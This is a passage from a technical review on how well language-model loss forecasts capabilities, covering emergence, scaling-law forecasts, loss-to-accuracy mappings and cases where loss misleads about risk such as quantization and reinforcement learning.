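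They tested the idea on a toy problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a network had to say whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 64 subtasks, in which the drop in average loss took 22.6 times as long as the drop on a typical subtask.

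Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. This would be harder under Minniti and colleagues' theory, in which the time needed to learn a piece is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and the difficulty depends on what the model already knows. A useful ability may therefore arrive late, but develop quickly once the model has learned a prerequisite.

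It is uncertain whether real language models learn like this. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss fell sharply at one size, but on most it improved at several sizes. This fits the theory if most predictions depend on many pieces, but it also fits the simpler idea that learning is gradual. The sharp drops could also be noise, since there was only one run per size. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Their theoretical model proves that a smooth average can hide abrupt gains, but not that it usually does.

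Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for hidden gains within a single training run. They tracked the loss on each example and also divided its changes among directions of movement in the model's parameters. Roughly, the change assigned to a direction is the slope of the example's loss in that direction multiplied by how far the parameters moved along it. They grouped examples whose losses changed at similar times. In a model that was learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by ordinary loss separated the digit positions. Splitting the loss by direction also revealed when the model learned to carry a digit. The method marks the moment of greatest acceleration in each curve. Every curve has such a moment, so the best evidence that these were real breakthroughs is that the groups correspond to recognisable skills.

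Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a transition in a model with only 3.6 million parameters, trained to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Over a short stretch of training, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters and the variety of its misspellings fell sharply, while the loss curves stayed smooth. The pattern was the same in all five seeds. Hong and Hong argue that their measures avoid the metric problem because they are continuous, but this is doubtful. They count a string as a word only if every letter is right, and by default the model writes the most probable character each time. As explained earlier, both choices can turn a gradual change in probabilities into an abrupt change in output.

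### Forecasting a single training run

Most of these researchers found transitions by examining a completed run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when a model would learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text, a model with this ability predicts B when A appears again. Earlier research had found that a simpler component forms first, an attention head that attends to the previous token. Howe used the appearance of this head as a sign that induction would follow.

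Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds. The models acquired induction between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) estimates the timing from settings such as batch size, so it would predict the same time for all 30. The warning component predicted the order in which the models would acquire induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median lead of 975 steps. A rule based on the training loss had the same correlation, but even with its threshold chosen in hindsight, its median lead was only 50 steps, which is too short to do much in response.

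The forecasts also had intervals about 300 steps wide. With the rule fixed beforehand, these intervals contained the step at which the ability appeared for 10 of 10 new models with a changed architecture and data, and for 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. The rule failed in two other tests. In the first, which used a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the warning appeared in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning induction. Requiring early signs of the behaviour as well removed these false alarms. In the second, halving the learning rate more than doubled the lead, so Howe replaced the fixed lead with a proportional one, based on the component typically appearing 84% of the way through the training that preceded the ability. The new rule passed a further test on five models.

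Howe doesn't claim that the method works for frontier models. Most dangerous capabilities have no known internal precursor, and finding one would be a research project. Developers also train each large model only once, so they have no comparison runs in which the ability was blocked and can't measure the false-alarm rate. A change in the training recipe could make the calibration inaccurate. Howe's evidence comes from one ability in very small models trained on artificial languages. In a survey of the wider field, Barez and colleagues describe nearly all evidence for early warnings as retrospective.

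### What survives of the metric argument

Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them, which seems right. A jump that appears only under exact-match scoring is still weak evidence of a sudden change in the model. But it is hard to maintain that a smooth metric would remove every jump, given Du and colleagues' flat probabilities and Zhao and colleagues' clusters.

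Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a jump. Within one training run, the parameters change in small steps, so a continuous metric measured often enough will nearly always show intermediate values. An "abrupt" change within a run is one that is fast compared with the time between tests, and a developer can respond by testing more often. Models of different sizes come from separate runs, so there are no checkpoints between them to test. A smooth trend across sizes may exist only in the average over many seeds, which the developer of a single large model never observes.

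These results count most against the hope that better metrics would make abilities predictable. A continuous score can reveal progress that accuracy hides, but it stayed at chance for every model with a loss above 2.2. When the score stays at chance, evaluators can't use it to predict whether the next model will also score at chance.

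## How well does loss predict success on tasks?

A developer can forecast the loss of a planned model quite accurately, but a safety policy depends on what the model will be able to do. On tasks where scores have already started to rise, the developer can try to convert the forecast loss into a forecast score. The usual method is to predict loss from compute, then accuracy from loss.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

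The developer trains a series of small models with increasing amounts of compute and measures their reference-solution loss on a benchmark. This loss usually falls along a smooth line, which the developer extends to the compute of the planned model. Each existing model also supplies a pair of numbers, its loss and its accuracy. Through these pairs the developer fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts at the score for guessing and levels off near 100%. For a test with four options, the curve might be

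$$\text{accuracy}(L) = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1+e^{\,s(L-L_0)}}$$

Here *L* is the mean loss on the correct answers, $L_0$ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between guessing and perfection, and *s* is the steepness of the curve.

Suppose *s* is 10 and $L_0$ is 0.8 nats. If the developer forecasts a loss of 0.8 and the model reaches 0.7, its accuracy will be 80% instead of the predicted 62.5%. The same 0.1-nat error would change accuracy only from 98.7% to 99.5% at a forecast of 0.4, and from 26% to 29% at a forecast of 1.2. Accuracy forecasts are therefore least reliable on the steep part of the curve, where a model goes from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time. The developer also has to estimate *s* and $L_0$, which is hard without models already on that part of the curve.

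OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forerunner of this method that went straight from compute to task success. The task was HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, and the forecast used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI fitted the formula

$$-\operatorname{mean}(\log \text{pass rate}) = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

where *C* is training compute and α and *k* are fitted constants. The left side behaves much like a loss, because it is the negative logarithm of a probability. If it is 3 nats for a small model and *k* is 0.2, a thousandfold increase in compute will reduce it to about 0.75 nats. The typical pass rate (the geometric mean over the problems) will then go from 5% to 47%.

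OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. But the formula covered only problems that every model in the series could solve at least once in many attempts, because OpenAI had no good way to estimate lower pass rates. It would therefore have excluded a dangerous task that small models never complete. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale.

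Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast that used both steps to predict the largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Meta trained its small models with up to 10²² arithmetic operations and the largest Llama 3 model with 3,800 times as many. The forecast was only slightly too low.

This is an impressive result for the first step but a weaker test of the second. To fit the sigmoid, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which was trained with about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. A developer forecasting an ability that no model has yet shown wouldn't have these intermediate points. The chat version of the new model scored 96.9% on the benchmark, so the forecast probably landed near the flat top of the curve, where an error in the loss has little effect on the predicted score.

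### Evidence that loss tracks scores

Meta's forecast covered one benchmark and one model family. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared 31 public models from many organisations on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured loss in bits per character on text that matched each area: web pages for knowledge, mostly Python code for coding, and research papers for mathematics. They chose recent text to reduce the chance that a model had trained on it.

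The correlation between average loss and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The fitted line's predictions of average score were typically off by 3.1 percentage points. The models differed in size, tokenizer, training data and sometimes architecture, so this is good evidence that loss helps predict scores across model families as well as within them.

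Loss also correlated strongly with scores on most individual benchmarks. The correlation was −0.95 for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, −0.89 for MMLU, and −0.88 for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Many models scored above 80% on HellaSwag, which left little room for differences between them. MMLU draws on exams and textbooks, and its correlation strengthened to −0.93 when Huang and colleagues measured loss on textbooks instead of web pages. The relationship was much weaker when they mismatched the text and the benchmark, for instance by comparing loss on code with scores on knowledge tests.

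An evaluator who wants to predict a narrow skill from domain loss therefore needs text close to that skill. For general knowledge, the correlation stabilised at about 3 million characters, or roughly half a million words. It may be hard to find that much good text about one dangerous technique, especially text that no model has seen in training.

Huang and colleagues left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the fit for mathematics because their very low loss on some benchmark questions suggested that they had probably trained on them. The Qwen models mostly scored higher than the fitted line predicted. Excluding them makes sense when studying the general relationship, but an evaluator has to judge a particular model. The study also covered only base models and fairly short texts. The models already had the abilities being tested, so the study provides no evidence about when a missing ability will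 emerge.

The relationship between loss and task scores may not be linear. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested newer coding models in several programming languages on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code. They first fine-tuned each model briefly so that its answers would be in a usable format. In their data, the logarithm of the average score was roughly linear in bits per character, with an error of 0.057. A straight line fitted to the scores themselves had an error of 0.115.

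On this account, equal reductions in loss multiply the score by equal factors. If one reduction takes the score from 20% to 30%, the next takes it to 45%, while a straight line would predict 40%. A line fitted to weak models would then underestimate strong ones, which is the more dangerous error for a safety forecast. This growth has to stop before the score reaches 100%. A sigmoid allows for both patterns, since its lower part curves upwards and its middle is nearly straight. Xuyang and colleagues also found that the fit was worse when they looked at one kind of coding work at a time, and worse for the database language SQL than for Python.

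More recent evidence covers models trained on repeated text or on text paraphrased by another model, which developers can use when they run short of fresh text. It isn't obvious that a given loss corresponds to the same task performance after such training. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on up to 64 passes over the same text or up to 16 paraphrases of each document. When they plotted accuracy on five benchmarks against loss on held-out text, runs of all sizes and both kinds fell on a single curve for each benchmark and for the average.

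This result extends Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss get about equal scores, because here the training method varied too. But all the models shared an architecture and a source of text, and the held-out text came from that source. On harder benchmarks, including GSM8K and HumanEval, models this small almost never succeed, so Qin and colleagues measured bits per byte on the reference answers instead. Those results show that one kind of loss predicts another, but not that the models could solve the problems.

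Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained eight models with 150 million parameters on repeated passes over the same small body of text. Seven used altered training examples, such as text with some tokens replaced at random or text in reverse order, and the eighth was a baseline. All seven had a lower loss than the baseline and a higher average accuracy on five benchmarks. But the model with the lowest loss, 3.792, averaged 42.9%, while one with a loss of 3.870 averaged 43.3%. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, six of the seven did worse than the baseline. Chen and colleagues warn that scores on single benchmarks are noisy for such small models, so these reversals may be chance, but a lower loss was still a poor guide to any one score.

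### Tasks that leave the curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks individually, using results from an earlier study led by Samir Gadre. Scores improved predictably on only 18 of them (39%), where "predictably" means that scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

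Loss may still help predict success on some of the other 61% of tasks. A score that stays flat and then rises sharply has the shape that the two-step method assumes. A trend may also be missing because the models were too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, showed no trend in a second group of models that Lourie and colleagues examined, but showed one in Gadre's models, which covered a wider range of losses. The 39% figure also depends on how much scatter counts as predictable.

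More seriously, the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. Both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did much better at the same loss when they measured it on computer code. On CoQA, a conversational reading test, the RedPajama models did better than the C4 models at the same loss measured on C4, and worse at the same loss measured on code.

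This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code than C4. A model trained on C4 has to be stronger overall to reach the same loss on code, so it also does better on tests in English. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that the text used to measure loss must match the benchmark. But the gap on CoQA was there even when loss was measured on ordinary web text, so choosing text that seems to match the benchmark doesn't guarantee that the models will fall on a single curve.

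Details of the test also matter. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction as loss fell in Gadre's study but improved steadily in the other study, even though Lourie and colleagues measured loss on the same text for both. Gadre's version had fewer answer options, and the studies also differed in architecture and question format, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. Lourie and colleagues drew all their data from these two projects, which they acknowledge may share unknown biases. They also think better methods could make forecasts of task scores from loss more reliable.

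### How a better prediction can lose a multiple-choice question

Many of these tasks are multiple choice, which adds a difficulty of its own. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from loss to accuracy in five model families. It begins with the total loss on the correct option, which gives the probability *p* of that option among everything the model could write. The evaluator then divides this by the total probability of the listed options to get the correct option's share:

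$$\text{share}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

The model gets the question right if the correct option has a larger share than any other. The loss on the correct option determines the numerator of its share, but the denominator also depends on the wrong options.

The following example shows how three models of increasing size might handle one question with four options, where A is correct:

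| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (correct) | 4% | 20% | 60% |
| Probability of B | 2% | 30% | 25% |
| Probability of C | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| Probability of D | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Total for the listed options | 8% | 60% | 90% |
| A's share of that total | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Loss on A (nats) | 3.22 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
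| Result | Right | Wrong | Right |

From the small model to the medium one, the probability of the correct answer, A, rises fivefold and the loss on it halves, but the medium model gets the question wrong. It has learned that one of the four listed options should come next, which raises the probability of each. It has also learned a common misconception that favors B, so B's probability rises more than A's. The large model is less prone to the misconception and gets the question right again.

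The same thing can happen to a whole benchmark. Suppose the small model gets 60 of 100 questions right. The medium model picks tempting wrong answers on 20 of those, but gets 10 of the other 40 right. Accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, even if the loss on the correct answer falls for every question.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much predictability each step removes. For every question in ARC Challenge, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute within a model family. About 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. Only about 40% did when it was the correct option's share, and even fewer did when it was accuracy. They found a similar pattern on the other benchmarks. The Brier score, which had made some jumps disappear in the mirage paper, didn't restore the correlation, because it also depends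 on the shares of the wrong options.

A model that puts more than half of its probability on the correct option of a multiple-choice question always gets the question right. Below that, the result depends on how the rest is divided. If the correct option has 40%, the model gets the question right when the three wrong options have 20% each, but wrong when one of them has the remaining 60%. To forecast accuracy question by question, a developer would therefore need to forecast the probability of every wrong option too. This might be possible, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. But among cases with the same probability on the correct option, the probability on wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude, and they did not try to extrapolate it.

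Meta's successful forecast was also for ARC Challenge. The results are compatible because Meta predicted the overall score, not the answers to individual questions. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that changes in the probabilities of wrong options don't cancel out in an average, since they matter only where a wrong option becomes more probable than the right one. But a fitted curve can account for this if wrong options become more probable than the right one about equally often in all models with the same loss. The forecast will fail if a new training method changes how often this happens at a given loss.

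### Averages, training recipes and narrow skills

The favourable and unfavourable findings conflict less than they seem to. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Gadre's team reported clearer trends after averaging over dozens of benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues found that most individual tasks in those same results were irregular. Both can be true because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. If 46 tasks each typically deviate from their trends by 10 points, and the deviations are independent, their average will typically deviate by about 1.5 points.

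Averaging is only part of the explanation, since most of Huang and colleagues' individual benchmarks also fitted well. They had chosen models that were already competent at the tasks, and had chosen text that matched the benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues kept tasks on which scores had barely moved or had no trend, so their situation was closer to that of someone looking for a new ability.

How well loss predicts task success also depends on how the models were trained. Qin and colleagues found the tightest curve, using models that shared an architecture and a source of text. Huang and colleagues compared very different models and found a typical error of about 3 points, even with matched text. Lourie and colleagues found separate curves for models trained on different data. Because models with equal loss can have unequal abilities, a curve from a developer's last generation of models may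 be wrong for the next one if the training data has changed.

A developer can forecast a model's average score very well and still completely miss a large change in a narrow dangerous skill. Suppose one task in a set of 50 measures the skill, and the pass rate on it rises from 5% to 80% with a new model. This raises the average over the set by only 1.5 points, about half the typical error in Huang and colleagues' fit.

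To forecast success on a particular skill, the developer needs a curve for that skill relating loss on reference solutions to pass rate, based on models that sometimes succeed. If no model succeeds, hints may raise the pass rate enough to measure. Otherwise the developer has to guess where the curve becomes steep. Recording the forecast before the training run ends, as OpenAI did, prevents the developer from adjusting the method to fit the result.

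Even a curve that fits well can leave a wide range of possible accuracies, because the loss forecast is uncertain. With the sigmoid from the start of this section, a forecast loss of 1.0 nats implies an accuracy of 34%. If the forecast could be off by 0.2 nats either way, the accuracy could be anywhere from 26%, barely better than guessing, to 62.5%. A developer whose capability threshold is 50% accuracy can't rule out that the model will cross it, so the developer should have the stronger safeguards ready and test checkpoints during the run.

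## When does loss mislead about risk?

After training, a developer can measure a model's loss precisely instead of forecasting it. The measurement can still hide or exaggerate the danger an attacker could pose with the model, depending on the kind of loss and how the developer trained it.

### Rare knowledge in a large average

Aggregate loss can hide danger because it barely reflects changes on rare subjects. If a dangerous technique accounts for one token in 100,000, a 1-nat improvement there lowers aggregate loss by 0.00001 nats. If the gap between two models' losses varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 1 nat, an evaluator would need 10 billion tokens to reduce the standard error to the size of that change. Even then, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the change came from the dangerous technique or from slightly better prediction of punctuation.

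Domain loss avoids most of this dilution. If all the text is about the technique, 100 tokens give a standard error of 0.1 nats, so a 1-nat improvement is easy to detect. But common words dominate text on any subject. If only one token in 50 of a virology paper depends on practical laboratory knowledge, a 1-nat improvement on those tokens lowers domain loss by 0.02 nats, and slightly better predictions of words like "of" and "the" could lower it by the same amount.

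Average loss on ordinary text can reveal little about rare knowledge. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) gives an example from quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it can run on cheaper hardware. At about 2.6 bits per parameter, two models' perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 44.7% and 47.6%, equivalent to increases in loss of 0.37 and 0.39 nats. Yet the first model gave 3.6% fewer correct definitions of rare English words than before quantization, while the second gave 43.6% fewer.

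Across nine series of quantized models, Singh and colleagues found that perplexity rose with the overall damage but didn't show what the damage was. Before quantization, one small model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterward, it said the word wasn't recognized as English, but it could still write "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". An evaluator who took higher perplexity as proof that a model had lost its dangerous knowledge could be badly wrong.

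Splitting the text into smaller groups helps reveal changes that an average hides. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) describes how language models learn to make English verbs agree with their subjects. Results for separate groups of sentences showed a series of steps, roughly in order of the distance between subject and verb. These steps were visible even in plain accuracy, so averaging across groups had hidden them, much as in the training runs that Kangaslahti and colleagues studied.

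It is hard to isolate the tokens that matter and score only those. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, compared prompts that differed only in a few decisive words, such as "herself" and "himself" after "Katherine can't help". On two grammar tests, the decisive words accounted for at most half of the difference in perplexity, so an evaluator who scored only those words would miss much of the models' response to the grammatical error.

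### Confident mistakes

Averaging can also hide a failure within one long answer, which makes reference-solution loss overstate what a model can do. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for copying a string of zeros and ones. Suppose a model correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string, and its confidence in each bit stays above one half by a fixed margin. Then for every sufficiently long prefix, there is another string of the same length that the model copies wrongly, even though its mean loss on the two is almost the same. If the model is certain about the first string, its mean loss on the strings it copies wrongly approaches zero as they get longer.

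The proof changes a single bit in a string of, for example, 10,000 bits. This alters the input so little that the model's probabilities barely move, so the model writes out the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. The mistake adds a limited number of nats to the total loss, which is then divided by the string's length to get the mean. A 10-nat mistake would add only 0.001 nats to the mean loss.

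The theorem applies to transformers that always pick the most probable token and never give any token a probability below some fixed floor. Their position encoding must also meet a mathematical condition, which most common methods do. Veličković and colleagues extend the argument to random sampling when the model is confident enough to copy the original string reliably. The theorem doesn't establish how common such failures are in ordinary use.

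They tested the idea by having two models copy a string of zeros and an otherwise identical string that ended in a one. The models were a small transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google. As the strings got longer, the losses on the two strings converged while the probability of copying the final one correctly collapsed. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

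Averaging the loss over all tokens can hide a single token that the model is very unlikely to produce. An evaluator can avoid this problem by adding up the losses instead. Suppose a model is certain of every token in a 10,000-token solution except one, to which it gives a probability of 1 in 100,000. The mean loss is about 0.001 nats, which looks almost perfect. The total is 11.5 nats, which means the model would produce this exact solution about once in 100,000 attempts on average.

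Confidence can distort loss even when the answer is a single token. Consider yes-or-no questions on which a model has accuracy *a* and always puts the same probability *c* on the answer it prefers. Its mean loss is

$$L = -a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c)$$

A model with 80% accuracy and 80% confidence has a loss of 0.50 nats. One with 85% accuracy and 99% confidence has a loss of 0.70 nats, because each mistake made at 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6 nats. Someone who always takes the model's preferred answer will be right more often with the second model, even though its loss is higher. At 99% confidence, the second model would need 89.3% accuracy to match the first model's loss. In this case reference-solution loss understates the danger, because the more capable model looks weaker.

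Too little confidence can also give the more accurate of two models the higher loss. A model with 80% accuracy and 60% confidence has a loss of 0.59 nats, while one with 75% accuracy and 75% confidence has a loss of 0.56.

The evaluator can correct for overconfidence by rescaling the probabilities without changing which answer the model ranks first. Reducing the confidence of the 85%-accurate model from 99% to 85% would lower its loss to 0.42 nats. But fitting the correction requires questions with known answers, and a correction that works for familiar questions may not work for unfamiliar ones.

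Veličković and colleagues found that loss can stop tracking accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. They trained a transformer to say whether a string contained an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94. On 128-bit strings it was positive, so checkpoints with a higher loss tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses. Transformers are notoriously bad at handling longer strings on this toy task, so the differences in accuracy may have been small. The result is still a reason to avoid using loss to compare models on problems unlike those in their training data.

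### Equal loss, unequal ability

Two models trained on the same text can have the same aggregate loss but different abilities. Liu, Xie and colleagues showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), using models that fill in missing words, an older design than today's chatbots. They generated artificial text from known probabilities, which let them calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. After a model's loss settled near that minimum, further training still improved its performance on other tasks. Larger models also outperformed smaller ones with almost the same loss.

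A lookup table of the correct probabilities for every gap in a text would have the lowest possible loss, but Liu and colleagues found that a trained network's internal representations were more useful than the table for learning other tasks. Loss measures only the final predictions, while a new task may depend on how the model arrives at them. The study used simplified text because researchers couldn't train models close to the minimum loss on real text, so it mainly shows that equal loss need not mean equal ability.

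The more recent *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) compares two ordinary language models, each with 3 billion parameters and trained on 250 billion tokens. One had 512 narrow layers and the other 128 wide ones. The wide model had the lower training loss, but the average benchmark scores were nearly identical, at 52.2 for the wide model and 52.3 for the deep one. The deep model did better on tests that required more reasoning, including the math problems in GSM8K. The models also used different learning rates, so depth may not be the only cause.

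For safety, what a model can do after fine-tuning often matters more than what the base model can do. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. The base model kept improving as training went from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens. But when the researchers fine-tuned both checkpoints to follow instructions, the later one did up to 3% worse on a test of that skill and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. Judging by the base model would therefore overstate what the fine-tuned model can do.

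To find out why, Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of much smaller models. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so it can undo more of what a heavily trained model has learned. The researchers didn't see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and it is unclear whether larger models would show it after longer training.

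Aggregate loss can understate risk when models are trained with different weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a billion-parameter model that differ only in this setting. The loss was 2.609 nats at the usual value of 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. After the models were fine-tuned on six sets of reasoning problems, including medical and biomedical questions, both versions with a higher loss did noticeably better than the usual one.

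An attacker can fine-tune a stolen or openly released model, so an evaluator who relied on pretraining loss would have underestimated the risk from those two versions. Models with a lower loss in the study still tended to do better after fine-tuning, although Han and colleagues had at most ten models in each group. They also note that for very large models with long training runs, a much lower loss may matter more than being easy to fine-tune.

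### Training for success instead of prediction

Post-training can raise task success without a matching fall in any of the three kinds of loss. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. If the reward is for a correct final answer, training doesn't require the model to get better at predicting other people's text.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, measured both success and reference-solution loss on mathematics problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and DeepScaleR, a larger collection from several sources. They used two models with 3 billion parameters, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. After each model wrote out its reasoning, they measured its perplexity on the correct final answer. For comparison, they also fine-tuned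 the models to predict the answers without any reasoning.

| | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen on MATH: success | 21% | 56% | 18% |
| Qwen on MATH: perplexity | 8.9 | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen on DeepScaleR: success | 14% | 38% | 12% |
| Qwen on DeepScaleR: perplexity | 13.1 | 34.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama on MATH: success | 17% | 43% | 14% |
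| Llama on MATH: perplexity | 67.3 | 13.9 | 2.6 |
| Llama on DeepScaleR: success | 10% | 29% | 10% |
| Llama on DeepScaleR: perplexity | 137.3 | 16.9 | 2.7 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled success in every case, but Qwen's perplexity barely changed on MATH and rose sharply on DeepScaleR. Direct fine-tuning cut perplexity to below 3 without making either model better at solving the problems. An evaluator who looked only at perplexity would pick the less successful model every time. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from learning the expected answer format, but that makes little difference when testing whether loss measures success.

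Training a model with rewards for correct answers can raise both its success rate and its loss. If the model already gets a problem wrong, lowering the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 0.0001% barely reduces its reward but raises the loss on that answer by 9.2 nats. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning steadily concentrates a model's probabilities on fewer outputs, which makes such large losses more likely.

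The result also depends on the reward and on how the evaluator measures loss. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues rewarded the Qwen model for the log-probability of the correct answer, it reached 38% success on DeepScaleR with a perplexity of only 1.8. The perplexities in the table treat each reasoning attempt separately, so a few bad attempts can raise them a lot. For the Qwen model trained on correct answers, averaging the answer's probability over 32 attempts before taking the logarithm reduced the loss from 3.55 to 2.38 nats per token.

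Reinforcement learning can also raise the loss on full solutions. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, had base models generate solutions to mathematics problems, then tracked the probability of those solutions during reinforcement learning. The models solved more problems on the first attempt but assigned lower probability to the correct solutions they had written earlier. Training reinforced solutions that were already likely and gave no signal on problems where the model never found a correct one. On one benchmark, a Qwen model gradually stopped writing code to solve problems and reasoned in words instead. Loss on reference solutions written as code would be a poor measure of what such a model could do.

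The higher loss did, however, reflect a real decline in the number of problems the model could solve over many attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 11.6% to 29.4% with one attempt per problem. But with 256 attempts, the share of problems it solved at least once fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. Nguyen and colleagues found that the probability of correct solutions and the number of problems solved over many attempts fell together. Reference-solution loss would hide the danger posed by someone who needs an answer at the first attempt, but may be a better guide to what an attacker can get by trying many times.

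The same figures show that extra computation can improve performance without any training. The base model went from 11.6% to 66.9% by making 256 attempts. Its parameters did not change, so its loss on any given text stayed the same. Picking out a correct answer from so many attempts is easy for a sum or a working exploit, but much harder for a laboratory procedure.

Tools have a similar effect, because a model can look up a fact that it couldn't have predicted. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes training a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to use a search tool. Training on questions from only one of seven question-answering benchmarks raised its average rate of exactly correct answers across all seven from 9.2% to between 27% and 31%, and to 35% in the best run. Loss on ordinary text, measured without the search tool, would not reflect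 what the model could find with it.

### No human scale

Evaluators often describe risk by comparison with people, such as by asking whether a model gives a novice the help that an expert could. Loss doesn't allow such comparisons, because people are bad at predicting tokens. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web, showing them the right token after each guess. Over more than 18,000 guesses, people were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even the small GPT-Neo-125M did better than every participant. Seven people each spent about five hours making more than 500 guesses and still did no better than average.

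Part of the gap came from unfamiliar tokens, and it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. Human perplexity was harder to estimate, since nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. In a second experiment, 54 people saw two candidate tokens and judged how likely each was to be the real one. Their estimated perplexity was worse than the smallest GPT-2 model's, though this may partly reflect how hard people find it to give well-calibrated probabilities. An earlier estimate put human perplexity at about 12, better than GPT-3's 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues reject that estimate because it relied on extrapolating far beyond the weak models then available.

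People could write more coherently than GPT-2 even though they were worse at predicting text. A writer needs only one good continuation, but achieving a low loss requires assigning suitable probabilities to every continuation that might occur, including obscure names and facts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model could predict text better than people and still be poor at planning.

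A safety threshold set at human-level loss would therefore have raised a false alarm about a small and largely harmless model in 2022. Using domain loss wouldn't solve the problem, because a virologist would probably also be bad at predicting the exact wording of other virologists' papers, which would reveal little about their laboratory skill. With a task-based test, the evaluator can give experts, novices and models the same problem and compare the results directly.

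### The case for loss

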